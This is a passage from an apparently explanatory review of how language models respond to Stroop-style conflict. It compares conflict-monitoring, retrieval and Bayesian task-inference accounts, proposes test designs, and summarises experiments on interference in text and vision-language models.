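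Errors also raise conflict, because the correct response is often still gaining strength when the network gives the wrong one. In another simulation, control made the network less ready to respond, and its answers after an error became slower and more accurate, as people's do.

It is less clear which conflict a monitor should measure. Botvinick and colleagues measured conflict only between responses. Parris and colleagues review a rival view in which whole tasks compete, and any readable word triggers the task of reading, even when it matches the ink color. A monitor of task conflict would therefore respond to congruent trials too, which would weaken the contrast between lists. Parris and colleagues previously defended task conflict, but now suggest that learned links from letters to sounds might explain the evidence without it. One reason they give is that people name the ink color of rare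 words more slowly than that of common words, which suggests that the particular word is competing.

In a language model, the nearest counterpart to *E* is a close split in probability between "red" and "blue" just before the answer. The written answer shows only which word was chosen. But a transformer, the usual design for language models, can also use the numerical states it computed at earlier positions, so information about the close split could still be available on the next trial. For conflict monitoring, the model would also have to use that information to give the ink more weight, which the architecture doesn't guarantee.

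### Retrieval of similar trials

The parallel episodic processing model, which simulates Schmidt's memory account, gives a head start to responses from earlier trials whose stimuli resemble the new one. Schmidt has also used the model to simulate skill learning, task switching and instruction following.

A simplified formula shows the core of the idea. The support for an answer *a* is the weighted share of earlier trials that had that answer:

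support(*a*) = (sum of *w*ᵢ over trials answered *a*) / (sum of *w*ᵢ over all trials)

The weight *w*ᵢ is larger when trial *i* is more similar to the present one. If similarity depends only on the word, the formula produces contingency learning. For example, if the word RED has appeared three times in red ink and once in blue, the response "red" gets a support of 0.75 regardless of the current ink color. Giving recent trials more weight produces feature binding.

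Transformers have a similar operation, called attention, though it differs from attention in the psychological sense. At each position the model computes a list of numbers called a query, *q*, and compares it with a key, *k*ᵢ, for each earlier position. It then averages the values, *v*ᵢ, which carry information from those positions:

*w*ᵢ = exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*), output = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *v*ᵢ

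where *d* is the length of the query and key. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) likens this to a kernel smoother, a statistical method that predicts a new case by averaging known cases and weighting the similar ones most. If the keys carry the earlier words or inks and the values carry the earlier answers, the output is the same kind of weighted vote as in the formula for support.

Training determines which features count as similar, and this greatly affects performance on the Stroop task. A model that matches items by word will show interference in a mostly congruent list. A model that matches them by ink will retrieve "blue" for every blue item, provided the earlier answers were correct. It would name the inks perfectly by copying, while appearing to follow the instruction. Testing it on a new ink colour, such as green, would reveal the copying, because the earlier items would contain no "green"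 answer to copy.

Two incongruent trials with no colour in common can still be similar in a more abstract way, because the word and ink disagree in both. A model might then copy the source of the earlier answer (the ink) instead of the answer itself. This kind of retrieval is hard to distinguish from learning a rule.

### Inference about the task

It is not obvious why a model trained only to continue text should learn from examples in a prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the puzzle with a prompt that gives Albert Einstein's nationality, then Mahatma Gandhi's, and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gives "Polish" the highest probability as the next word.

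Their answer is that ordinary documents have a consistent character, which they call a concept. A model that has to continue a document does better if it works out the concept, for example that the text is a series of short biographies. Examples in a prompt are evidence about the concept in the same way:

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over all possible concepts. This is Bayesian inference: each hypothesis gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the data. Xie and colleagues call it implicit because nobody programs the model to do it.

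Xie and colleagues proved the result for artificial documents generated by hidden Markov models, which move at random between unseen states and produce a token from each. The proof uses the ratio of the prompt's probability under a rival concept to its probability under the true one. If the logarithm of this ratio settles at −*r* per example, with *r* positive, the rival's relative weight shrinks roughly as e^(−*nr*) after *n* examples. The true concept comes to dominate if each example reveals more about it than the prompt's unnatural joins obscure. They call this condition distinguishability.

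In the Stroop task, the two obvious concepts are "name the ink" and "read the word". Both give the same answer on congruent trials, so a list of only congruent trials cannot distinguish them, however long it is.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model assigns probabilities to two rules, "colour" and "word". Before any trials, the odds of "colour" to "word" are 1 to 4, so "colour" has a probability of 20 per cent. These odds reflect both the instruction and the model's habits from training. A correctly answered incongruent trial is seven times as likely under "colour" as under "word", and a congruent trial is equally likely under both.

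Let *L* be the log-odds of "colour" against "word", with a starting value of *L*(0) = ln(1/4) = −1.39. Each correctly answered incongruent trial adds ln 7 = 1.95 to *L*, and congruent trials leave it unchanged. The odds rise from 1:4 to 7:4 after one such incongruent trial, 49:4 after two and 343:4 after three, giving "colour" a probability of 64, 92 and 99 per cent respectively.

Psychologists have long used models that add up log-odds in this way. *A Normative Theory of Decision Making From Multiple Stimuli* (Shvartsman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) applies the method within single trials of tasks such as the flanker task, where a person accumulates noisy samples of the target and distractor until they respond. In the present example, each piece of evidence is a whole trial.

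Without forgetting, only the number of incongruent trials matters, so one just before the current trial counts as much as one thirty places earlier. A mostly incongruent list accumulates these trials faster, so its congruency effect is smaller at first. But both lists soon make "colour" almost certain, and the difference in accuracy disappears.

Now let the model forget a little:

*L*(*t*) = 0.2 *L*(0) + 0.8 *L*(*t* − 1) + *x* ln 7

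*L*(*t*) is the log-odds after trial *t*, and *x* is 1 if that trial was incongruent and 0 if it was congruent. At each step, the log-odds move 20 per cent of the way back to their starting value, *L*(0). In a long random list with a share *p* of incongruent trials, the average log-odds settle at *L*(0) + 5*p* ln 7. The table gives the log-odds, with the probability of "word" in brackets.

| Incongruent trials | Average | After a congruent trial | After an incongruent trial |
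|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.05 (26%) | 0.56 (36%) | 2.51 (8%) |
| 50% | 3.48 (3%) | 2.51 (8%) | 4.45 (1%) |
| 75% | 5.91 (0.3%) | 4.45 (1%) | 6.40 (0.2%) |

Leaning toward "word" hurts the model's performance only on incongruent trials, so the congruency effect grows with the percentages in brackets. The effect is larger in the mostly congruent list and after a congruent trial. The model thus shows both human effects without a conflict detector. In the mostly congruent list, three congruent trials in a row are enough to bring the average log-odds down to −0.14, which again slightly favors "word".

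On the log-odds scale, the previous trial makes a difference of 1.95 in every list. On the probability scale, the difference is about 29 percentage points in the mostly congruent list and about 1 point in the mostly incongruent list. An experimenter could therefore find that the sequence effect depends on the list when measuring it in probabilities but not in log-odds.

This mechanism only partly reproduces the human effects. Both rules give the right answer on a congruent trial, so the mechanism never makes congruent trials harder. In the human Stroop data with predictable timing, however, the whole sequence effect came from congruent trials.

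The leaky equation is also identical to the conflict-monitoring rule when λ is 0.8, β is *L*(0), and α*E* is 9.73 on incongruent trials and zero on congruent ones. In Botvinick and colleagues' model, *E* would fall as control rose, but that difference is subtle. If every earlier answer is correct, it will be hard to distinguish the two mechanisms by how performance rises and falls across trials.

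### How well real models fit the account

According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), Xie and colleagues were the first to interpret in-context learning as Bayesian inference, and several other Bayesian accounts followed. The worked example also assumes that evidence adds up in log-odds and that it fades.

For the adding up, the best evidence comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, whether it would say various statements. The prompt already contained up to 128 answers in the character of, for instance, a psychopath. They described the log-odds of another answer in character as

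*b* + *gN*ᶜ

where *b* is the starting point, *N* is the number of examples, *g* is the strength of the evidence and *c* is less than 1, so later examples add less than earlier ones. They also pushed the model's internal activity in a fixed direction, a method called activation steering, which shifted the log-odds by a constant amount, as a change in the prior would. The combined formula's predictions for held-out data correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities, averaged over five characters.

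The fit is close, but all the examples in a prompt favoured the same character. Stroop lists are harder because they mix informative and uninformative trials. A constant ratio of 7 to 1 per trial also overstates what later trials would contribute, because the returns diminish.

The number of contrary examples needed to change a language model's prediction depends on the strength of its prior. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) gives a Bayesian model in which three examples with flipped labels nearly reverse the original label probabilities. If the prior is instead equivalent to *m* earlier examples, almost all with the old label, three contrary examples raise the probability of the new label to about 3/(*m* + 3), which is 75 per cent if *m* is 1 and 3 per cent if *m* is 100.

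Several experiments support forgetting as a mechanism. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models a sequence of 100 coin flips in which the probability of heads was 75 per cent for the first 50 flips and 25 per cent for the rest. They compared the models' predictions with a running count of heads and tails in which the old counts are multiplied by a fixed factor at every flip. The best-fitting factor ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across eight models. It was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B, so a flip lost half its weight after five or six more flips. It was 0.47 for the version trained to follow instructions, so a flip lost half its weight after about one more. These factors apply to counts and are not directly comparable with the 0.8 in the example.

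Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, used a version closer to the example. They gave models rolls of a loaded die whose favoured face changed halfway, and numbers drawn around a shifting average. Their formula raises the earlier belief to a power γ before each update, which multiplies its log-odds by γ. The best-fitting γ was below 1 for every model, and lower for models trained to follow instructions. This is the example's leak without the pull back to *L*(0). Without that pull, the example's two averages would be 2.43 and 7.30, and both effects would remain. Tran and Steenhuis (2026), in *Forgetting as a Feature*, report that models' forgetting balances stability and adaptability much as human memory does.

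In the coin and die experiments, the source of the data changed partway through. Discounting old evidence makes sense if the source may have changed, so the fits do not show how much a model forgets in a list whose mix of trials stays constant.

Gupta and colleagues also told the models how biased the coin was. Models without instruction training mostly gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 per cent, whatever the stated bias. Instruction-trained models did somewhat better. Showing as few as three flips improved predictions substantially, though even 100 did not make them fully match the coin's bias. Examples can evidently affect predictions more than a statement in the prompt does, but matching a stated probability is a different task from naming an ink colour.

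One result also complicates the retrieval account. The total attention a model gave to a stretch of flips was unrelated to the quality of its estimate, with correlations of 0.02 and −0.03. Total attention is therefore a poor guide to how much an earlier trial matters, but a small part of the network could still do the copying without noticeably changing the total.

The main objection to the Bayesian account is that language models' predictions do not always behave as a Bayesian's should when the order of the data carries no information. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) considers data of this kind, such as the results of patients in a clinical trial. A Bayesian who has seen 50 patients should make the same forecast for patient 51 as for patient 100. The forecast for patient 100 should still be the same on average if the forecaster first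 imagines results for the patients in between, which is called the martingale property. In experiments with Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this property held over short runs of generated data, but the predictions drifted over longer runs in some settings. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian's should.

This rules out the strict claim that in-context learning is Bayesian inference. It is less of a problem for the worked example, which already violates the same requirement by giving recent trials extra weight in a list whose order is irrelevant. If models are sensitive to order even in such simple data, a sequence effect in a Stroop list would be unsurprising and would not be evidence of conflict monitoring.

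### When the history contains errors

The example so far assumes that every earlier answer was correct. Suppose instead that the model answered with the word on an incongruent trial, and that this wrong answer stays in the prompt. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, an answer that breaks a rule counts against that rule, so the error favours "word" by 7 to 1 and *x* becomes −1. Without forgetting, one error moves the odds from 1:4 to 1:28, and a second moves them to 1:196.

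If the model gets every incongruent trial wrong, the leaky equation gives average log-odds of −3.82 in a list with 25 per cent incongruent trials and −8.68 in one with 75 per cent. Both human effects reverse, so that a list with more incongruent trials pushes the model further toward reading, as does an incongruent previous trial. If the model gets only some incongruent trials wrong, the direction of the effects depends on whether right or wrong answers are more common among those trials.

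An error can also make later errors more likely. A model that starts with "colour" behind "word" at 1 to 4, and always follows the more probable rule, will read the word on its first incongruent trial, which strengthens "word" further. Hu and Lewis's *n*-back experiment showed this kind of drift. If one correct incongruent trial were inserted at the start, "colour" would lead 7 to 4, and without forgetting the model would answer correctly from then on.

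Conflict monitoring predicts that the model's next answer should improve after an error, because errors usually come with high conflict, which should increase attention to the ink. If an experimenter writes a wrong answer into the history, the effect should depend mainly on the conflict in the model's own processing and little on the written word. Under retrieval, an error should affect only similar trials. After answering "red" to RED in blue ink, the model is likely to give the same answer when that stimulus returns, but a trial with other colours should be unaffected.

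The table compares the mechanisms in their simplest forms, with retrieval limited to specific words, inks and answers.

| | Conflict monitoring | Retrieval of similar trials | Inference about the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly incongruent list | Smaller congruency effect on all items | Smaller effect where words predict the answer; no difference on diagnostic items | Smaller effect on all items; without forgetting, the difference in accuracy fades as the list goes on |
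| Incongruent previous trial | Smaller effect; incongruent trials get easier and congruent ones harder | Smaller effect only through repeated words, inks or answers | Smaller effect, entirely from incongruent trials; without forgetting, older trials count equally |
| Colours new to the list | Adjustment carries over | No adjustment, as there is no matching answer to copy | Adjustment carries over |
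| Correct answers in the history | Adjustment follows the conflict, whatever the written answers | Helps on trials that share the ink; a shared word can help or hurt | Incongruent trials strengthen "colour" |
| Word-reading errors in the history | More attention to the ink after each error | Repeats the errors on similar items | Errors strengthen "word"; both effects reverse if they outnumber correct incongruent answers enough to outweigh them |

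## How to test for the effects in a language model

Conflict monitoring, retrieval and task inference can all produce a smaller congruency effect in a mostly incongruent list. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs test items that stay the same while the rest of the list changes. An experimenter can also control a model's history more fully than a person's.

### A list of 40 trials

A test can use ten colours, split into two sets of five. The inducers use red, blue, green, yellow and orange, and the diagnostic items use purple, pink, brown, black and grey. Each word appears four times, so there are 20 inducers and 20 diagnostic items, in random order.

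| List | Each inducer word | Each diagnostic word | Congruent overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly congruent | four times in its own colour | twice in its own colour, once in each of two others | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Mostly incongruent | once in each of the other four colours | the same | 10 of 40 (25%) |

As in the human experiments, only the diagnostic items count towards the result, because they are the same in both lists.

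The inducers are a poor measure, as *A spatial version of the Stroop task* shows for people. In the mostly incongruent list, the congruency effect on inducers disappeared in errors and reversed in response times. Under standard control theories, frequent conflict can remove the interference from a mismatch but cannot make mismatches easier than matches, so something other than conflict must have helped with the mismatches.

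The inducers need at least three colours. With only red and blue, every incongruent RED is in blue ink and every incongruent BLUE is in red, so a model could answer all 20 inducers from the word alone. If the diagnostic set also had only two colours, a model that learned to name "the other colour" would be right on incongruent diagnostic trials and wrong on congruent ones, which would reverse the congruency effect without the model using the ink. Three inducer colours leave two possible answers for each incongruent word, and five leave four. A model could still learn to avoid the word, but this would show up as errors on congruent diagnostic trials.

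The lists still differ in how well the inducer words predict the answer, because a congruent inducer always predicts it and an incongruent one does not. Schmidt points out that informative stimuli attract people's attention, so words may get more attention in a mostly congruent list for reasons unrelated to conflict. A third list can test this by always showing each inducer word in the same wrong colour, such as RED in blue and BLUE in green. Hutchison's 2011 experiment included both kinds of mostly incongruent list, and Spinelli and Lupker report that the two kinds reduced the congruency effect on diagnostic items equally. The same result in a model would make predictiveness an unlikely explanation.

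A single list yields only ten congruent and ten incongruent diagnostic answers, so one error changes accuracy for that condition by ten percentage points. Repeating the same prompt adds no information if the software always picks the most probable word. The experimenter needs many lists with new random orders, and the two colour sets should swap roles in half of them.

### Consecutive trials

A different list works better for testing the sequence effect. Odd-numbered trials use red and blue, and even-numbered trials use green and yellow. Each word appears equally often in its own colour and in the other colour of its set. As a result, no word, ink or answer repeats on the next trial, and the word does not predict the ink colour. Using only two colours per set is not a problem here, because half the trials are congruent, and a model that always named the colour other than the word would get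 all of those wrong.

Schmidt and Weissman (2014), in *Congruency Sequence Effects without Feature Integration or Contingency Learning Confounds*, found robust sequence effects in people with this kind of design, as did several other studies cited by Lee and colleagues. However, colours from the trial before last can reappear, and a model can use that trial as easily as the last one. In a random order, these repetitions are equally likely in all four cells, so they add noise but no bias. In a short prompt, the experimenter can avoid them by using new colours on every trial.

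All four cells are necessary because a model could do better on II than on CI for several reasons. The scores in these invented examples are the log-odds of a correct answer, so higher is better.

| Pattern after an incongruent trial | CC | CI | IC | II | CC − CI | IC − II | Sequence effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every kind of trial improves | 4.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
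| Only incongruent trials improve | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Incongruent trials improve, congruent ones get worse | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

II exceeds CI by 1.0 in every row, even the top row, which has no sequence effect. Task inference predicts the middle row and conflict monitoring predicts the bottom row, and these two predictions differ only on congruent trials.

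### Rewriting the history

An experimenter can replace a model's earlier answers and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) did this with an adding task. Models received a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number, and had to keep a running sum as new words arrived. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which shows that length alone reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell further when more of the earlier answers were wrong. Length alone had almost no effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters, but errors in the history still reduced their accuracy.

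*The Cost of Failure* (2026) points out that natural histories cannot separate these causes, because harder tasks lead to both more errors in the history and more failures later. In its experiments on ALFWorld, a simulated household that a model navigates through text, inserting errors into otherwise matched histories lowered the success rate by about six percentage points. A model that performs well without a history may still do worse with one, since *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that earlier wrong answers can mislead even models that start out very confident.

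For the Stroop task, the experimenter can supply correct answers to earlier trials, wrong answers or none. The wrong answers should include some that name the word ("red" for RED in blue ink) and some that name a colour that is neither the word nor the ink ("green"). If both kinds reduce later accuracy equally, the model may just be continuing a run of wrong answers. If only the word-naming errors make later word-naming more likely, the model has shifted towards reading the word.

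If the history contains no answers, it still includes the words and ink colors but doesn't show which of them to name. A list effect that persisted under this condition would be evidence against both copying and inference from earlier answers. If the effect disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because the conflict may not have arisen on earlier trials that the model never had to answer.

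Histories of correct and wrong answers need separate tests, since one may affect the model more than the other. In the *n*-back experiment described earlier, Hu and Lewis found that runs of correct two-back or three-back answers influenced Gemma 2 27B much less than runs of wrong one-back answers did.

The experimenter can also test for a sequence effect by showing the same final trial after the same 39 trials in different orders. If the final trial is PINK in brown ink, for example, the experimenter can swap a congruent trial just before it with an incongruent one from the middle of the list. The prompt still contains the same trials, so any change in the probability of "brown" comes from their order. To test for a list effect, the experimenter keeps the last few trials fixed and changes the inducers before them, so that a sequence effect isn't mistaken for a list effect. In both tests,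 the experimenter must supply the answers to the earlier trials, because a model that answers for itself might answer differently in each version of the prompt.

### Number, proportion and length

The two 40-trial lists differ in both the number and the proportion of incongruent trials. A longer list with the same structure separates the effect of number from that of proportion. Each history below comes before the same test trial.

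| History | Trials | Incongruent trials | Proportion incongruent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, mostly congruent | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Short, mostly incongruent | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Long, mostly congruent | 120 | 30 | 25% |

If a model accumulates evidence about the task without losing any, the two histories with 30 incongruent trials should help it equally. If older evidence loses influence, or if control depends on recent conflict, the long history should have about the same effect as the short mostly congruent one.

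The long history also takes up three times as much of the prompt as the short ones, so the short ones need irrelevant text in front of them to equalise the length. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that earlier work on distracting material did not compare it with an irrelevant block of at least equal length. Rows of coloured Xs would be a bad filler for Stroop lists because the correct answer to each row can only be its ink colour, so each row would be evidence that the task is to name colours.

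### Reasoning before the answer

Many models can write out extended reasoning before they answer, and experimenters can switch this off in some of them. In Sinha and colleagues' adding task, Qwen3 models with reasoning on were equally accurate at turn 100 regardless of how many earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Their written reasoning did not refer to those answers. Removing the history also reduced the effect of earlier errors in models without reasoning.

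If a Stroop list effect disappeared with reasoning on, that would suggest that the earlier trials mainly influence quick answers, because a model that had come to treat word reading as its task should make the same mistake in its reasoning. But reasoning may also make the task so easy that no effect could appear. Answer probabilities also stop being a useful measure, because once the written reasoning has concluded that the ink is blue, "blue" is almost certain to follow. The experimenter should therefore count errors over many sampled answers.

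### Misunderstanding the task

A model can perform badly because it is doing a different task from the intended one. An earlier study found that GPT-3.5 did much worse on 2-back and 3-back tasks than on 1-back, and concluded that it had a human-like working-memory limit of about three items. Hu and Lewis instead examined which letter each model retrieved. Four weaker models retrieved the right letter every time in the 1-back task, but no more than 22 per cent of the time in the 2-back and 3-back tasks. The one they studied most closely kept retrieving the previous letter, as if the task were still 1-back. GPT-3.5 and Gemma 2 27B tended to start correctly and then gradually stray from the task.

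They also measured the probability each model assigned to a set of answers that fitted each version of the task. Llama 3.1 70B assigned higher probability to the answers for the correct version when given only the instructions. Gemma 2 27B did so only after a demonstration, and Qwen 1.5 14B did not do so even after one.

The Stroop equivalent is to score each incongruent trial against both the ink color and the word, which shows whether the model is naming the ink or reading. Congruent trials can't show this because both tasks give the same answer. Hou and colleagues required above-chance accuracy on congruent trials as a minimum standard, and 51 of their 54 models met it, but they note that a model can pass by reading the word. Single incongruent trials with no preceding trials are a better check.

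The wording of the instruction matters too. Teker and colleagues deliberately asked "What color is the word in this image?", which could refer to the ink or to the colour that the word names. Interference persisted with both wordings they tried on one model, but its size depended on how specific the prompt was. An experimenter can therefore run both lists with a vague instruction and with a precise one. If the list effect appears only with the vague instruction, the incongruent trials probably clarified the task. Hu acknowledges that this may have happened in the two-word experiment. Such clarification is the mechanism proposed under task inference, but it is a confound in a test of conflict adaptation.

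The required answer format can also hide a model's abilities. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared more and less demanding tests of the same abilities in 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In number analogies, for example, they either had the model write the answer or compared the probabilities it gave to a fixed set of options. Models generally scored lower on the more demanding versions, and the gap tended to be larger in smaller models. In a Stroop prompt, a small model can learn from earlier trials to reply with a single colour word. It can learn this equally from both lists, so this should not create a list effect, but the improvement over a list could be mistaken for growing control. Directly comparing the probabilities of the colour names removes much of this problem.

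### Floors, ceilings and scale

Suppose that in the mostly incongruent list, accuracy falls from 99 per cent on congruent trials to 95 per cent on incongruent trials, and that in the mostly congruent list it falls from 90 to 65 per cent. Whether these results show a proportion congruency effect depends on the scale used to compare accuracy.

| Fall in accuracy | Percentage points | Log-odds | Logarithm of the probability |
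|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to 95% | 4 | 1.65 | 0.04 |
| 90% to 65% | 25 | 1.58 | 0.33 |

The congruency effect is about six times as large in the mostly congruent list when measured in percentage points, but almost equal in the two lists when measured in log-odds. Hu used the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, which has the same problem as percentages near the ceiling. On that measure, the effect is eight times as large in the mostly congruent list.

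The right scale depends on the purpose. Log-odds suit the task-inference account, in which evidence adds up in log-odds, while percentages show how often a user would see a mistake. The experimenter should choose the main scale in advance but report both. For right-or-wrong answers, *Mirror symmetry and aging* recommends logit models, which analyse single trials in log-odds. Averaging percentages can produce confidence intervals that extend above 100 per cent, such as 65 to 115 per cent.

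Converting accuracy to log-odds does not remove ceiling and floor effects. Log-odds are infinite at 100 per cent accuracy, so Hu and Frank had to leave one model out of a chart. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the counts of both correct and incorrect answers. Even then, one error in 200 answers lowers the log-odds from 5.99 to 4.89, a change two thirds as large as the falls in the table. A model that names the word on every incongruent trial already has zero accuracy on those trials, so a mostly congruent list cannot lower it. Smaller lettering or fainter ink can reduce a near-perfect vision-language model's accuracy enough to leave room for it to rise or fall, provided that the model can still name the same inks when Xs replace the words.

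## Experiments on Stroop interference in language models

The mix of trials in a list or the type of the previous trial can change the congruency effect only in a model that shows one. Language models show the effect, but its size depends heavily on how the experimenter presents the task. Averaged over dozens of models, accuracy falls by about 4 percentage points on incongruent trials when the words appear in real colour in an image, and by 37 points when a written label states the ink colour instead.

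### Coloured words in images

Wang and colleagues gave 47 vision-language models the Stroop task and several related tasks. In some of these, a word contradicts a photograph, such as "skateboard" written over a tennis racket. In others, the scene contradicts common knowledge, such as a dolphin in the mountains when the model is asked where the animal naturally lives. Their main result was a drop in accuracy from 85.2 per cent on congruent items to 56.7 per cent on incongruent ones. Judging by the breakdown by task, very little of this drop seems to come from naming ink colours.

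| Task | Congruent | Incongruent |
|---|---|---|
| Name the ink colour of a colour word | 96.8% | 93.1% |
| Read the colour word | 95.3% | 93.8% |
| Identify the central letter in a row (flanker) | 87.3% | 86.0% |
| Name an object with a word written over it | 97.7% | 81.3% |
| Answer from knowledge despite the scene | 95.1% | 69.4% |
| Judge a property such as style or emotion despite a written label | 97.1% | 56.2% |

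The gap for ink naming is 3.7 points, which could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.15). The headline averages are also hard to reconcile with the breakdown. The lowest congruent average for any of the ordinary tasks is 85.9 per cent, so no weighted average of them can be 85.2. The flanker gap is about 43 to 45 points in the main text, but 1.3 for letters and 3.5 for numbers in the breakdown. The figures of 85.2 and 56.7 per cent are therefore a poor estimate of Stroop interference.

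Teker and colleagues found much stronger interference in six small open models, the newest from 2024. When the researchers asked what colour the word was, Kosmos-2 never named the ink colour of an incongruent word. Only LLaVA named the ink colour more often than the word, and it named the ink colour for just 54.4 per cent of incongruent images.

That question is the ambiguous one discussed earlier, and more specific prompts gave very different results. Qwen2-VL-7B named the ink colour on 60 per cent of incongruent images when a short prompt asked for it. Accuracy dropped to 31 per cent with a longer prompt that also told the model to ignore the written word. Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the word may have primed the model to attend to it, although the two prompts differed in other ways too. With further wordings, its accuracy ranged from 24 to 97 per cent. Wang and colleagues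 also had models choose between two answers, whereas Teker and colleagues let them answer freely. Differences in the questions may therefore explain the contrast between the two experiments as much as differences in the models do.

Part of the interference may start before a model processes any question. Teker and colleagues studied CLIP, the image-caption matcher, by extracting a vector (a list of numbers) for each word and each ink that characterised the images containing it. They then edited an image's representation by subtracting one vector and adding another, for example to turn RED into BLUE. Editing the word made the image match the new caption better than the old one for every pair of words, but editing the ink did so for only 36.7 per cent of pairs. The word vectors were about twice as long as the ink vectors (6.36 against 2.99), and the ink vectors all pointed in similar directions.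 CLIP's representation of ink is weak and poorly separated, though a better method of extracting colour might find more of it.

In the usual design of a vision-language model, an encoder similar to CLIP processes each image by itself, so earlier trials cannot make the encoder represent the ink color more strongly. Any conflict adaptation would have to occur in how the language model uses the encoder's output.

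### Written labels and letters

Hou and colleagues found far more interference when a written label gave the ink color than Wang and colleagues found with images, even though a label removes the problem of seeing the ink. Hou and colleagues tested 54 open models from 23 families, ranging from 0.36 to 141 billion parameters. The human figures come from an earlier experiment in which about 520 people saw real ink.

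| | Congruent | Incongruent | Incongruent trials answered with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.6% |
| People | 97.6% | 92.5% | 4.2% |

The models lose about seven times as many percentage points of accuracy as people do. In log-odds, computed from these averages, their loss is only about twice as large (2.3 against 1.2), because people start closer to 100% accuracy.

The models lost accuracy on incongruent trials almost entirely because they answered with the word. Other errors made up 6.9 per cent of answers on these trials, close to the 7.4 per cent error rate on congruent trials. Mismatches revealed how often the models gave the wrong field of the text, a mistake that congruent trials conceal because the fields match. They evidently did not make the models generally worse at the task.

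When a prompt uses labels instead of colored ink, both features are words, so the practice explanation for automatic reading does not apply. A preference for RED must come from something else, such as its position in the prompt, the phrase that introduces it or a weak grasp of the instruction. Selecting the right field is reasonable to measure and arguably closer to how people use language models, but results with labels may not predict results with ink.

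Hou and colleagues do not report accuracy by previous trial type, so their averages cannot show a sequence effect, whether or not the models could see earlier trials.

Results on the flanker task vary just as much with format. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 32 rows of five to eleven letters, using 30 prompt wordings. The models had to give one answer if the middle letter was X or C and another if it was B or V, so XXCXX is congruent and BBCBB is incongruent. Accuracy was almost perfect on congruent rows and about 40 to 60 per cent on incongruent ones, where people score 93 to 96 per cent.

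With two possible answers, guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. But the models were plainly not guessing on congruent rows, so the outer letters must have determined many of their answers. The reason may be simpler than poor attention, since the models may, as de Langis and colleagues note, have trouble with the idea of a centre. A model that cannot find the middle letter will do well on congruent rows such as XXCXX and badly on incongruent rows such as BBCBB, even if it is otherwise following the instruction.

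Hou and colleagues used rows of text arrows to measure flanker interference, the rise in errors on incongruent trials. Only 18 of the 54 models beat chance on congruent rows, where every arrow gives the right answer. In those 18, interference exceeded the human figure by 32 points. Across all the models, it averaged 12.5 points, compared with 5.9 in people, a difference that was not reliable. This average was low largely because it included models that could not do the task.

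In the later *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis and colleagues compared two models with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy on incongruent rows from 47 to 91 per cent in a version of Llama 3.1 8B, and from 64 to 99 per cent in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The models often wrote thousands of tokens for a decision that takes people less than half a second, and they wrote just as much for congruent rows as for incongruent ones. If conflict had triggered extra effort, the models should have written more for incongruent rows.

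The same researchers also used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, which measures cognitive flexibility. The player must work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning every 10 to 15 cards. With instructions adapted from the human version, the six text models sorted 12 to 32 per cent of cards correctly, compared with 77 per cent for healthy adults. Picking one of the three rules at random would give about 33 per cent. Explaining a strategy helped some models, but none exceeded 52 per cent.

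In the 2025 experiments, accuracy in all six models declined over the conversation, even though they had more and more feedback to use. The cause is less clear, because the 2025 and 2026 results suggest different faults. Between 31 and 50 per cent of answers followed the previous rule in the 2025 results, which suggests that the models persisted with it. At most 10 per cent did in the 2026 results, which suggests that the models failed to find any rule. Neither fault is Stroop interference, because models have to discover the rule in this game, whereas they are told it in a Stroop task.

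### Interference behind correct answers

A model can answer every trial correctly and still be affected by the distractor. In the flanker experiments of de Langis and colleagues, models gave the right answer a lower probability on incongruent rows even when they chose it. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, built a whole experiment around this kind of hidden interference. (This Wang is not an author of the image experiments.)

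The experiment uses familiar words with temporary new meanings. A prompt might state that a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", then ask for a word related to "doctor" according to that glossary. The right answer is "forest", and the familiar distractor is "hospital". A neutral version puts a word with weaker associations, such as "class", in place of "doctor" and leaves the two possible answers unchanged. The lead of the right answer in either version is

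*S* = ln P(forest) − ln P(hospital)

and interference is the lead in the neutral version minus the lead in the conflict version. Since there is no congruent version, this is interference in the narrow sense and not a congruency effect.

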